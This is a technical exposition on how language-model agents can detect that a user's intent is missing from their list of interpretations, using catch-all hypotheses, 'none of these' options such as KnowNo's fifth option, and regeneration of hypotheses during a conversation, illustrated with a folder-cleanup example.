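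When Wang and colleagues instead asked the models to classify the latest message, the models recognised 25% of the conflicts on average, and the best model recognised 53.3%. They mostly mistook the rest for normal conversation. A four-billion-parameter model trained for the task beat Claude Opus 4.8 on the full benchmark, so a small separate monitor may be more practical than relying on the assistant. A conflict between two stated requirements is easier to define than a poor fit between an answer and an agent's unstated list of interpretations, so these figures may overstate how well a model would notice that the right interpretation is missing.

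False alarms are common too. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled the user messages in 109 real conversations for feedback on the previous response, such as praise, a rephrased request or a correction. GPT-4o-mini found 35.9% of the messages that contained feedback, and 38.9% of the messages it flagged contained none. It is a small, older model, but the task is hard for people as well. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations, and their agreement was substantial but imperfect (a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect).

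Unspoken dissatisfaction gives an even fainter signal. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) compared users' messages with the users' own reports of whether they were dissatisfied. Random guessing would have an average precision of 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied cases, and the best detectors scored up to 15 points higher. Changes from the user's previous message seemed to help, and methods that look for anomalies appeared particularly effective. This is close to measuring surprise against the user's own earlier style.

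*TRACE* (2026) uses a detector that looks for explicit signs, such as a thumbs-down, a tool error or an abandoned session, and implicit ones, such as repetition, repair, negative sentiment and drift in meaning. The detector passes a conversation on for diagnosis if its confidence exceeds a threshold or if it finds an explicit sign.

The right threshold for deciding that no listed interpretation fits depends on how often that happens. Zhang and colleagues studied 16,596 sessions from a deployed agent and found a mismatch between the user's message and intent in 23.7% of the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed. Suppose a detector catches half of the mismatches and raises a false alarm in a tenth of the other sessions. If 23.7% of sessions have a mismatch, about 61% of its alarms would be right. But those mismatches include omitted details and mistaken premises that an agent's list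 might well cover. If the true intent is missing from the list in only 5% of sessions, about one in five of the same detector's alarms would be right.

A correction after the agent acts is more reliable, but its value depends on what the user says. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) planted errors in responses, such as swapped names, and measured how often models fixed them. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 81.7% of cases without feedback, 84.9% when the user said only that the response was wrong, and 90.9% when the user identified the problem without giving the answer. In one of the four test categories, saying only that the response was wrong lowered its success rate by 5.2 points. In the folder conversation, the agent could eliminate D if the user said only "wrong", but it would learn nothing about client names.

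Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include such corrections in their agent's planning. The value of acting now is the immediate reward, plus the expected reward of acting again after a correction, minus the burden on the user of making that correction. When corrections are easy to make, the agent often finds that asking is no better than acting and letting the user object. It estimates this by drawing an intent from its current beliefs and simulating how a user with that intent would react. An agent certain of D would simulate only users who are happy with the renamed files, so it would expect no corrections.

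## Adding a catch-all hypothesis

To keep the folder agent from becoming certain of a wrong reading, a developer can add a catch-all hypothesis, K, which stands for "something not listed here". The probabilities of all five hypotheses sum to one, so the original readings A to D (delete duplicates, delete old reports, sort by year, rename) can now total less than one.

To apply Bayes' rule, we need K's prior weight and the probability of each possible answer under K. Both are hard to choose because K doesn't describe any particular intent. As a first attempt, we can give each of the five entries a prior weight of 0.2 and assign probability 1/2 to both yes and no under K, whatever the question. Under the other four entries, the answers in the original table have probability 1. The user wants client names removed (F) and truthfully answers no twice.

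| Stage of the conversation | A | B | C | D | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "Should any files be deleted?" answered no | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| "Should files be moved into new folders?" answered no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

D now ends at 0.8, where without K it reached 1. But K hasn't moved, although the user's intent really is missing. Bayes' rule gives its new weight as

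P(K | q, y) = P(K) × P(y | q, K) / P(y | q).

Each "no" had a probability of 1/2 both under K and under the whole list, so the fraction is 1. It is also 1 for either answer to any yes/no question that splits the named readings evenly. K still limits the agent's confidence, but these questions can never raise K's probability.

Other questions can even lower K's probability. If the agent asks about deletion again in different words, the user says no again. That answer has probability 1 under D and only 1/2 under K, so K's probability falls to 0.11 and D's rises to 0.89.

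K's probability rises only when the named readings predict the user's answers badly. If the agent asks "Shall I rename the files?" and the user says no, that rules out D, and K's probability becomes 1. If the answer model includes a 5% error rate, K's probability rises more slowly. The three noes raise it from 0.2 to 0.41, and three more noes to reworded versions of the same questions raise it to 0.66.

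### An old dispute about "something else"

Statisticians have argued about both of K's numbers since at least 1962. In a discussion published that year, which the philosopher Deborah Mayo transcribed in *G.A. Barnard* (2014), George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data, so there is no reason for the probabilities of the listed ones to sum to one. Leonard Savage replied that you can always complete the list with a catch-all, "something else", whose probability is poorly defined but usually very small. Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered, "We do not know."

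Dennis Lindley was willing to give unlisted hypotheses a probability ε and to state all other probabilities on the condition that no unlisted hypothesis was true. Barnard pointed out that ε, which usually denotes a small number, could be anything up to 1, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". Egon Pearson remarked that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional, "and when you come to the answer you forget about it". An agent that assumes its list of interpretations is complete makes this mistake whenever it acts on a posterior of 1, which is conditional on the user's intent being on the list.

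In 1970, Abner Shimony gave the catch-all a place in a theory of scientific reasoning. He wanted scientists to stay open to theories that nobody had proposed yet, and he advised against giving the catch-all a numerical weight. Kyle Stanford later called these unproposed theories "unconceived alternatives". In 2006, he argued from the history of science that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported just as well as the ones they accepted.

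Wesley Salmon argued in 1990 that one would have to guess the future history of science to work out how probable the evidence is under the catch-all. The catch-all stands for every hypothesis that nobody is taking seriously, including all those that nobody has thought of. Some of these would make the evidence certain, but that doesn't settle how probable the evidence is under the whole collection. Salmon proposed comparing only the serious contenders, because the catch-all's unknown likelihood cancels in the ratio of two contenders' posteriors.

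This is a good answer for a scientist who has to prefer one theory to another. But an agent can also leave the folder alone, and it can't tell from the ratio of D to C whether D is probable enough to act on.

### Leaving the numbers open

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, turn Shimony's advice into a formal system they call open-minded Bayesianism. They give the catch-all an unspecified prior τ between 0 and 1 and multiply the prior of every listed hypothesis by 1 − τ. They also represent the catch-all's predictions with a symbol that has no assigned value. The posteriors therefore have no numerical values, but the ratios between the posteriors of listed hypotheses do, and adding the catch-all doesn't change them.

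The catch-all is useful when someone thinks of a new hypothesis. Part of the catch-all's probability goes to the new hypothesis and the rest stays with the catch-all, a process the philosopher John Earman described as "shaving off". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which becomes an explicit possible cause of patients' symptoms.

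In Wenmackers and Romeijn's example, a food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. If she considered a careful and a careless kitchen equally probable beforehand, the careless one is now more than three million times as probable. But even a careless kitchen would produce five positives only about three times in 10,000, so she begins to suspect that the test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If contamination and a careless kitchen have equal priors, the same five results make contamination 3,125 times as probable.

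The folder conversation works the same way if the agent thinks of F after the two noes. Suppose F takes half of K's original 0.2. F predicts both answers with certainty, as D does, while the rest of K gives them a probability of 1/4. When the agent recalculates from the start, D has 0.62, F has 0.31 and K has 0.08. The agent's first guess about K was also inconsistent. If half of K's weight belonged to F all along, K should have given the two noes a probability of at least 1/2, but the agent had used 1/4. This is a small example of Salmon's difficulty, since the agent could correct the number only after it had thought of F.

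Giving a new hypothesis full credit for old answers is risky. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's system loses a standard guarantee, that a Bayesian's predictions eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis. The guarantee can fail if the agent keeps adding false hypotheses, each fitted to the data already seen. A repaired version keeps a form of the guarantee by crediting a new hypothesis with only the probability that the agent itself had given to the past data. Under that rule, F would start at 0.1, and only later answers could raise it. This caution seems sensible when an agent gets its interpretations from a language model, which can write one to fit almost any conversation.

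Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that their system can guide belief only on the supposition that the truth is among the listed hypotheses. An agent deciding whether to change someone's files must also allow for the possibility that the user's intent is not on its list, so it needs at least a rough number for K.

### What the catch-all should predict

Even odds are probably not a neutral choice for K's answers, because someone who wants a thing that nobody listed will truthfully say no to most specific proposals. If K assigns "no" a probability of 0.8 on both the deletion and folder questions, the same two answers raise K from 0.2 to 0.39, and D ends at 0.61. If that probability is 0.3 instead, K falls to 0.08 and D reaches 0.92, even though the user's answers and K's starting weight are unchanged. Arnould and colleagues require 0.8 confidence before acting, so their agent would keep asking in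 the first case and rename the files in the second.

K also changes which questions are worth asking. The table again uses even odds for K and a weight of 0.2, and adds an absurd question for comparison. Under the named readings, the probability of a yes is 0.3 for the question about outside readers, 0.1 for the question about the documents' contents, and 0.01 for the question about Latin.

| Question | EIG without K | EIG with K | Weight of K after a yes |
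|---|---|---|---|
| "Should any files be deleted?" | 1 bit | 0.80 bits | 0.20 |
| "Should files be moved into new folders?" | 0.81 bits | 0.68 bits | 0.33 |
| "Will anyone outside the company see these reports?" | 0 | 0.02 bits | 0.29 |
| "Should anything inside the documents change?" | 0 | 0.10 bits | 0.56 |
| "Should the reports be translated into Latin?" | 0 | 0.23 bits | 0.93 |

The question about outside readers now scores 0.02 bits instead of zero, but that is a fortieth of the deletion question's score, so the agent still won't ask about outside readers. The score is low because K's vague prediction of 0.5 is close to the named readings' prediction of 0.3. If the list included F itself, with a prior of 0.2 and a 0.9 probability of a yes, the same question would score 0.18 bits.

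The Latin question scores higher than either of the useful questions. K gives a yes even odds on any question, even a silly one, so the scores favour questions to which the named readings most firmly predict a no. If K instead predicted a yes 20% of the time, which might well match how a user with an unlisted intent would answer, the question about the documents would be worth only 0.01 bits. The developer must therefore choose between a K that responds properly to a run of noes and one that leads the agent to ask questions that test its list.

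When K has a weight of 0.2, the uncertainty about whether the list is complete is 0.72 bits, so even a question that settled this for certain would score less than the deletion question's 0.80 bits. The agent therefore narrows the named readings before it asks about K. By then D has reached 0.8, and the agent may already be acting on it.

If the agent does go on asking, the question "Shall I rename the files?" is worth 0.27 bits, whereas an agent without K would score it at zero. The user with client names in mind would answer no, and the agent would learn that the user's intent was not on its list. But asking about deletion again is also worth 0.27 bits, because D predicts that answer with certainty too and K gives yes and no equal probability on every question, even a repeated one. The score therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the renaming question, which would save the files.

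### Offering "none of these"

A menu gives K a prediction of its own. The agent asks, "Do you want A, B, C, D or none of these?" Someone with an unlisted intent now has an obvious reply. Suppose K predicts "none of these" with probability 0.9, and each named reading allows a 0.02 chance of it, for users who don't recognise the description of what they want. The reply then raises K from 0.2 to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02) = 0.92.

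The reply is 45 times as probable under K as under any named reading, a far larger ratio than the three contradictory noes gave. But the result still depends on K's starting weight. If the developer had set it at only 0.01, the same reply would raise it to 0.31, and the agent would think the user had probably overlooked a correct option.

The 0.9 is optimistic, since people often choose a listed option over "other". If only three in ten users with an unlisted intent would pick "none of these", that reply would still raise K from 0.2 to 0.79. But the other seven would choose a listed option that seemed close enough, making the agent more confident in a wrong interpretation.

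When K has a high probability, the agent has good reason not to act on any of the named readings. With K at 0.92, each has a probability of 0.02 and is almost certainly wrong. But no file operation corresponds to "something not listed here", so the agent has to find out more, hand the task back, or ask the user what they want.

### KnowNo's fifth option

KnowNo, a robot planner described in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), used this last approach. A language model reads an instruction and a description of the scene and writes four possible next actions. The program then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five, and asks the model which letter is correct. The probability the model gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

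In one sample prompt, the robot is at a counter with a top drawer and a middle drawer, and a person says "Put the Coke in the drawer please." The model's options include the top drawer and a bottom drawer but not the middle one, so someone who meant the middle drawer would need the fifth option, the catch-all.

KnowNo calibrates the model's confidence before the robot relies on it. The researchers label the correct option in 400 scenarios and use conformal prediction to set a cut-off, much as in den Hengst and colleagues' chatbot. In a new scenario, the robot acts if only one option passes the cut-off and asks a person to choose if several do. When the right answer is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the missing action.

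The guarantee is that, with 99% probability over the draw of the calibration set, the robot completes at least the target share of new scenarios. For this to hold, the new scenarios must come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the text given to the model must describe the objects correctly, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen action, and the person must help faithfully. The model's confidence doesn't have to be accurate, but a poorly calibrated model makes the robot ask for help more often.

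Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. One sorted toy food on a table, with a target success rate of 75%, and the other did kitchen tasks, with a target of 85%. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a threshold. They tuned the simpler rule to choose correct plans as often as KnowNo did.

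| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | never |

The robot met its target for correct plans in both settings and needed less help than with the simpler rule. In the kitchen, it completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly because some grasps failed, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

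These figures pool all the scenarios. A target of 85% allows failure in 15% of them. If the right action is off the list in only 5%, the robot could discard "an option not listed here" every time and still meet the target. A rare gap in the list can therefore go unnoticed unless the calibration treats those scenarios separately.

The later paper *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) keeps the conformal calibration and tries to improve the model's confidence. Before the model judges the options, the method gives it three worked explanations of why certain options were valid in similar past tasks. Liang and colleagues report that this yields smaller sets of options and fewer unnecessary questions, with the same kind of guarantee.

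They also criticise how KnowNo measured success. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, the older measure counts this as a success as long as the intended drink is in the set, even though the robot has asked a bad question. Their replacements include an overask rate, which measures how often the robot asks about clear instructions, and an overstep rate, which measures how often it acts confidently but wrongly. The overstep rate is more useful here because it would count the renamed files.

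### Whether language models choose "none of the above"

KnowNo's fifth option works only if the language model gives it a reasonable probability when the other four are wrong. Researchers can easily test this by replacing the correct answer in a multiple-choice exam question with "none of the above."

*None of the Others* (2025) did this with two sets of questions, in English and Spanish. Every model's score dropped substantially, and several did worse than random guessing. The paper attributes this to models relying on memorized answers, and probably also having learned in training that an option of this kind is less likely to be correct than the others. The drop was smallest for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, two models trained to reason at length before answering.

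The wording of the option matters too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 school mathematics problems with five options, the last of which was "Something else". The model scored 69.67% when that option was right for a fifth of the problems, but 16.67% when it was right for all of them, below the 20% expected from blind guessing. Changing the words to "None of the above" raised the second score to 32.33%. With eleven options, the model scored about 12% with either wording. People have similar trouble. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tested the option both as the right answer and as a wrong one, and reports parallel patterns in humans and language models.

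GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the results for reasoning models suggest that current models do much better on such tests. A model that can solve a test problem only has to notice that its answer isn't among the options. It can't do the same with the folder request, because however well it reasons, it can't work out from "Clean up the reports folder" that the user wants client names removed, and all four readings look sensible.

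Position can also distort the model's choice. When Ren and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-3.5, the model was biased towards the letters D and E over A and B. The program had shuffled the options, so the bias did not depend on their content. With calibration, 87% of the system's plans were still correct, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for the original model. An agent that took K's weight directly from such a model would have no calibration to compensate for the bias.

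### How much weight to give it

A developer could instead choose K's weight by looking at the list and judging how much it leaves out, but people are bad at this. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips each branch would cause. Some saw the full diagram with six named branches, and others saw one with three of those removed. Everyone was told that the named branches probably didn't cover all the possibilities.

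Anyone who noticed what was missing should have moved its share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results.

| Participants and removed branches | "All other problems" on the full diagram | Share it should have had after removal | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
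| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students gave the catch-all about a third of the share it should have had, and mechanics with an average of 15 years' experience gave it about half. Most of the missing share went to the branches still shown, as D absorbs the probability that A, B and C lose. A follow-up study found that people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

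Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for this error. They identified the main cause as availability, meaning that people judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and unlisted causes come to mind less easily. Uncertainty about which category a cause belongs to made the error worse. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were less biased, but they still didn't adjust fully. A developer who reads four sensible interpretations of a request and decides that they cover 80% of users could easily be making the same mistake.

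Records of what past users wanted are a better guide to K's weight, and Good-Turing estimation can't replace them. If the language model never produced the confirmed intent in 15 of 99 requests, 0.15 is a reasonable starting weight. But the right weight varies by request. An unlisted intent is much less likely for "Delete the duplicates in this folder" than for "Clean up the reports folder", so a developer with enough data would set separate weights for vague and specific requests.

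Barnard's complaint that the weight could be anything still applies where there are no records. But an agent without K has also chosen a weight, zero, which is the one value that no answer can correct. Lindley's own advice, which he called Cromwell's rule, was to assign zero probability only to things that are logically impossible.

How much K's exact starting weight, w, matters depends on the stakes. With even odds for K's answers, the two noes leave K at w and D at 1 − w. Under the scoring used earlier, a correct action earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 6, and handing the task back earns nothing. Renaming the files is then worth 10(1 − w) − 6w, which is positive for any w below 0.625. A developer unsure whether to set w to 0.05 or 0.4 can use either, because the agent would rename the files in both cases. If a wrong action loses 40 points, the limit drops to 0.2, so the agent would rename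 the files at 0.05 but not at 0.4.

A larger weight also means more questions for users whose intent is on the list. At 0.3, the two noes leave D at 0.7, so an agent that requires 0.8 has to ask a third question. If the user does want the files renamed, a yes to "Shall I rename the files?" brings D to 0.82. For the person with client names in the reports, the third question prevents the mistake, provided the agent asks about the plan instead of asking about deletion again.

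Earman also worried about fixing the catch-all's weight permanently. Each new hypothesis takes its share from what is left of the catch-all, so later ones start with less and less. If F takes half of K's 0.2 and the next new reading takes half of the remainder, F starts at 0.1 and the next reading at 0.05, only because the agent thought of it later. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this problem by never giving τ a value. An agent that needs a value can reset K from its records each time the list changes, since a longer list should miss fewer users' intents but will still miss some.

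The initial weight on K matters less when the agent asks a question whose likely answer is very different under K than under the named readings. If the user picks "none of these" from the menu, K becomes more likely than not as long as its initial weight was above 0.022. A developer may not be able to justify 0.2 over 0.1 or 0.3, but all three are above that threshold. A weight below it would imply that a language model's list covers about 98% or more of what people mean by "clean up", which few developers would claim.

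## Generating new interpretations after the answers come in

A catch-all hypothesis can keep the folder agent from taking a wrong action, but it doesn't identify what the user wants. That requires interpretations that weren't on the agent's list, which regeneration produces by prompting the language model again during the conversation. The first list was based on a five-word request, but later lists can also use every answer the user has given since.

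### The procedure

When the conversation went wrong, the agent's list held four interpretations: delete duplicates (A), delete old reports (B), sort by year (C) and rename (D). The user wanted client names removed (F) and had truthfully said no to both deletion and new folders. This time, the agent takes six steps instead of renaming the files.

1. It keeps the readings that fit the answers so far. Only D survives.
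2. It gives the language model the request and both answers, and asks for further readings that fit them and differ from one another. Suppose the model returns five: remove comments and tracked changes (E), remove client names (F), convert the reports to PDF (G), move old reports into an archive folder, and give all the files consistent names.
3. It checks each new reading against every past answer. The archive reading conflicts with the "no" about new folders, so the agent drops it.
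4. It removes duplicates. Giving the files consistent names is the same as D.
5. It reweights the list. With equal weights, D, E, F and G have 1/4 each.
6. It rescores the possible questions.

The last step changes what the agent asks. "Should anything inside the documents change?" had an expected information gain (EIG) of zero when the list contained only A to D, because the answer would be no under all four. Now the answer would be yes under E and F and no under D and G, so the question's EIG is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes/no question. If the user says yes, one more question separates E from F, and the agent removes the client names after four questions in total. The EIG formula is the same as before, but it gives a better question because the list of interpretations is better.

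The third step matters because language models often propose interpretations that conflict with their prompt. In one guessing game run by Choudhury and colleagues, the answers had established that the target was a man associated with civil rights, but GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

### When to regenerate

An agent can generate new interpretations after every answer or only when there is a sign that it should. The table shows when each rule would first trigger regeneration in the folder conversation, assuming the answer model allows no errors and the agent asks "Shall I rename the files?" before renaming them.

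| Rule | First regeneration |
|---|---|
| Every turn | After "no" to deletion |
| When the effective sample size falls below half the list | After "no" to folders |
| After a surprising answer | After "no" to renaming |
| When no reading is left | After "no" to renaming |

The last two rules take effect late. After the second answer, D is still on the list and neither answer was surprising, so an agent that acts at 80% confidence renames the files. The user can give the third "no" before the renaming only if the agent states its plan first; otherwise, the user complains afterward. The list becomes empty only when every reading on it has been ruled out, including the one the agent was about to act on. If the agent only lowers a reading's probability after a contrary answer, the list never becomes empty.

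The effective sample size is a rough count of how many readings still share the probability:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ P(r)², summed over the readings.

It is 4 at the start of the conversation, 2 after the first answer and 1 after the second. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses this trigger in a program that infers a goal from someone's actions. When the number falls too low, the program can bring back goals it dropped earlier. It can choose only from a fixed set of goals, but a folder agent could use the same trigger to prompt for new readings.

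This trigger acts just before the agent would have renamed the files. It would also act for a user who does want the files renamed, because the probability concentrates on D in the same way. That user would have to answer four questions instead of two.

An agent that regenerates its interpretations every turn finds missing ones earliest but uses the most computing. By the tenth question, it must check each new interpretation against nine past answers, so 15 new interpretations require 135 checks. An interpretation kept from the previous turn only needs to be checked against the latest answer.

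### BED-LLM

BED-LLM, a method from Choudhury and colleagues, regenerates its hypotheses every turn and aims for at least 15. The prompt lists the most recent answers first and instructs the model to vary its hypotheses along features that the answers haven't settled. If too few hypotheses pass the checks, the method prompts the model again, for up to three rounds, and keeps the earlier hypotheses in context so that the model doesn't repeat them.

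The method checks a candidate by using the language model to estimate how likely each of the user's past answers would be if that candidate were the target. It rejects the candidate if any of those probabilities is below 0.2. It gives the remaining candidates equal weights, and the agent asks the question with the highest EIG. When only one candidate remains, or when a direct guess is the most informative question, the agent asks "Is it this one?" A wrong guess counts as one of the 20 questions, and the agent adds the "no" to the history used to check later candidates.

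If the answer model assumes a 10% chance of error, an answer that contradicts an interpretation has a probability of 0.1 under that interpretation, which is below the 0.2 cut-off. One mistaken answer from the user therefore removes the correct interpretation, and the check removes it again each time the model generates it.

The table gives GPT-4o's success rates in 20 Questions, with 100 targets in each category. The unfiltered version takes the model's suggestions without checking them against the answers. With plain prompting, the model simply asks its next question.

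| Targets | BED-LLM | Unfiltered suggestions | Plain prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 93% | 25% | 45% |
| Celebrities | 86% | 52% | 45% |
| Things | 64% | 19% | 34% |

For animals and things, an unchecked list of candidates was worse than no list, probably because the agent asked questions to distinguish between candidates that earlier answers had already ruled out.

Both versions of the list-based agent ask for new candidates after each answer, so the 68-point gap for animals measures the effect of the filter, not what regeneration adds. Choudhury and colleagues also tested changes to the scoring rule, the probability model and how the agent picks the best question, but they kept regeneration on in every test. The open-set tests by Hu and colleagues don't separate the effect of regeneration from the rest of their method either.

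The agent makes its first list before receiving any answers, so that list can't depend on the target. With 100 different targets, a list of 15 animals that never grew would contain the target in at most 15 of the 100 games on average, and a list three times as long would contain it in at most 45. GPT-4o won 93 games, so most of its wins must have come from candidates it generated after receiving some answers.

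A much longer first list might have worked just as well, since a language model can name hundreds of animals, but nobody has a similar catalogue of what people mean by "clean up". Answers in 20 Questions are also more helpful than most. Each "yes" gives a trait of the target, such as being a mammal or living in trees, but learning that a user doesn't want files deleted gives an agent little reason to think of client names.

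### Particle filters with proposed goals

Statisticians have long used sequential Monte Carlo methods, or particle filters, which keep a small set of weighted hypotheses (particles) and revise it as data arrive. Newer versions use a generator to propose hypotheses that weren't in the original set.

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) built a program to model how people guess a goal. An observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word. The blocks in each scenario could spell between 145 and 807 English words. After every move, the program adds new words to its collection of guesses by completing the letters already stacked, and weights each word by how well it explains all the moves so far. It then cuts the collection back to its original size, favouring words with high weights. For example, if "i" goes on top of "nk", the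 program may propose "pink". If the next move puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes unlikely, because someone spelling it would need the "p" free.

Checking the proposals helped most when the proposals were poor. When a crude rule that ignored the latest move generated five proposals at a time, the right word received an average probability of 0.071 without checking and 0.162 when the program checked the proposals against the moves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also compared the program's guesses with those of 100 people. The program's guesses overlapped with people's more than did the guesses of a method that considered every possible word from the start, but people's guesses still resembled one another more.

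*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* replaces word completion with a language model. Each hypothesis is a rule written in both English and Python, so the program can run it to check whether it fits the examples. After each new example, the language model proposes revisions based on the data and all the current rules. In a test with 250 hidden rules for transforming lists of numbers, the program made five proposals at a time and predicted which rules people would find hard more accurately than an earlier program that searched through up to 500,000 candidates. This is evidence that a language model can replace a huge search with a few good suggestions. However, the test measured how closely the program resembles people, who also miss correct rules.

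### Regenerating after a bad prediction

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent asks a language model for new equations only when its best current one predicts badly. The prompt includes the data and, where available, the current equations and the pattern of their errors. The agent scores each new equation against all the data collected so far, rescales the equations' weights to sum to one, and drops the weakest.

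In one benchmark, the agent must find the formula for the speed of an enzyme reaction. It starts with three measurements, nine standard formulas and up to 12 proposed by the language model, then chooses 22 more experiments. In one example, the formulas fit poorly enough at steps 6 and 15 to trigger new proposals. The second batch contained a formula that sharply reduced the error on new experiments.

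For the same kind of reaction, the agent's formula after 15 experiments was the true one multiplied by three unnecessary factors, and it predicted well enough to pass. For a reaction with a different law, the agent settled on a wrong formula and failed, while a competing system passed. Across the benchmark, Murphy's agent needed fewer experiments than the alternatives. The benchmark compares complete systems, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from adding equations.

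Economists have a formal counterpart to this rule. Pietro Ortoleva (2012), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, describes a decision maker who is unsure which prior to use. She has a degree of belief ρ(π) in each possible prior π and begins with the one she believes in most. If she learns something to which that prior gave a probability above a threshold ε, she applies Bayes' rule as usual. If the probability was ε or lower, she reconsiders her choice of prior and switches to the one with the highest value of

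ρ(π) × π(news),

where π(news) is the probability that π gave to what she learned. Then she updates the new prior by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the folder agent has two priors. One spreads its weight evenly over A to D, and the agent's belief in it is 0.9. The other covers changes inside the documents, such as E and F, and the agent's belief in it is 0.1. The agent assumes that 5% of answers are mistaken and sets ε at 0.05. Two noes have a probability of 0.26 under the first prior, so the agent keeps it. A third no, to renaming, lowers the probability to 0.045, which is below ε, so the agent reconsiders. It multiplies its belief in each prior by the probability of the three noes under that prior. This gives 0.9 × 0.045 = 0.04 for the first and 0.1 × 0.86 = 0.09 for the second, so the agent switches to the second.

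If ε is zero, the decision maker changes her prior only after something she considered impossible happens, which corresponds to an agent waiting until its list of interpretations is empty. A higher ε makes her change it sooner. But in a long conversation, every sequence of answers is improbable. Five questions that each split the list in half give any sequence a probability of about 0.03, so a developer would have to apply the threshold to each answer rather than to the whole sequence.

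Ortoleva's decision maker also has the second prior ready before she needs it, whereas the folder agent has to rely on the language model to write one when the first fails.

### Using the same answers twice

An interpretation that the model writes after seeing the answers will naturally fit them. If the agent then scores the interpretation by how well it fits, it counts the answers twice, once in producing the interpretation and once in supporting it.

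The two noes in the folder conversation show how this can distort the weights. Suppose that 10% of all users who type the request want the files renamed (D), and 2% want each of E, F and G. All four readings predict both answers, so among the four, D should have a probability of 10/16, or about 0.63, but equal weights give it 0.25. With nine new readings instead of three, equal weights would give D 0.1, so its probability would depend on how many alternatives the developer asked for.

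After regeneration, the test for a missing reading also has to start over with new answers. With a 5% error rate, three "no" answers had a probability of 0.045 under the original list, but they have a probability of 0.86 under F or any other reading that predicts all three. The higher probability isn't evidence that the new list contains the true intent, because the model chose those readings to fit the answers.

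Particle filters have a standard correction, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use. Each new hypothesis gets the weight

weight = prior × likelihood / probability that the generator proposes it.

Suppose users want F and G equally often, with a prior of 0.02 each, and the answers have a probability of 0.9 under each. After seeing the answers, the generator proposes G 30% of the time and F 2% of the time. Then G gets a weight of 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.06, and F gets 0.02 × 0.9 / 0.02 = 0.9. In 100 draws, G appears about 30 times and F about twice, so each has a total weight of about 1.8, and the correction cancels the generator's bias toward G.

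To apply it, the agent needs both the prior and the proposal probability. A program that completes words from letter statistics can calculate how often it proposes each one. The proposal probability is much harder to obtain for a language model that writes varied batches from which the agent then removes duplicates. The program in *Induction and Inquiry* treats every rule in its current pool as equally likely to be proposed, so the division doesn't change their relative weights.

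That program relies on a preference for short descriptions instead. In its experiments with number categories, each extra word divides a rule's prior by about 2.7, so six extra words added to fit awkward data make the prior about 400 times lower. Murphy's agent similarly penalises an equation's score for each adjustable parameter. These penalties suit scientific laws better than requests, because a request's length doesn't indicate how many people want it. For example, "remove client names" and "rename the files" are both three words long, so a penalty on length would not favour the more common one.

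A simpler protection is to wait for a new answer before acting on a new interpretation. Before the agent asks "Should anything inside the documents change?", E and F both predict a yes, so the answer is a fair test of both. This follows the cautious version of open-minded Bayesianism, in which a new hypothesis gets no advantage over the others from data the agent saw before adding it.

### Comparing weights before and after

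When E, F and G join the list, the probability of D falls from 1 to 1/4 and the entropy rises from 0 to 2 bits, although the user hasn't said anything new. Strict Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, but Filbry and colleagues point out that an agent that never broke this rule could never consider an interpretation it left out at the start.

The agent therefore can't use falling entropy to track its progress, and a confidence of 0.8 means something different after each change to the list of interpretations. The ratio between two interpretations' probabilities is still meaningful if the agent scores both against the whole conversation in the same way.

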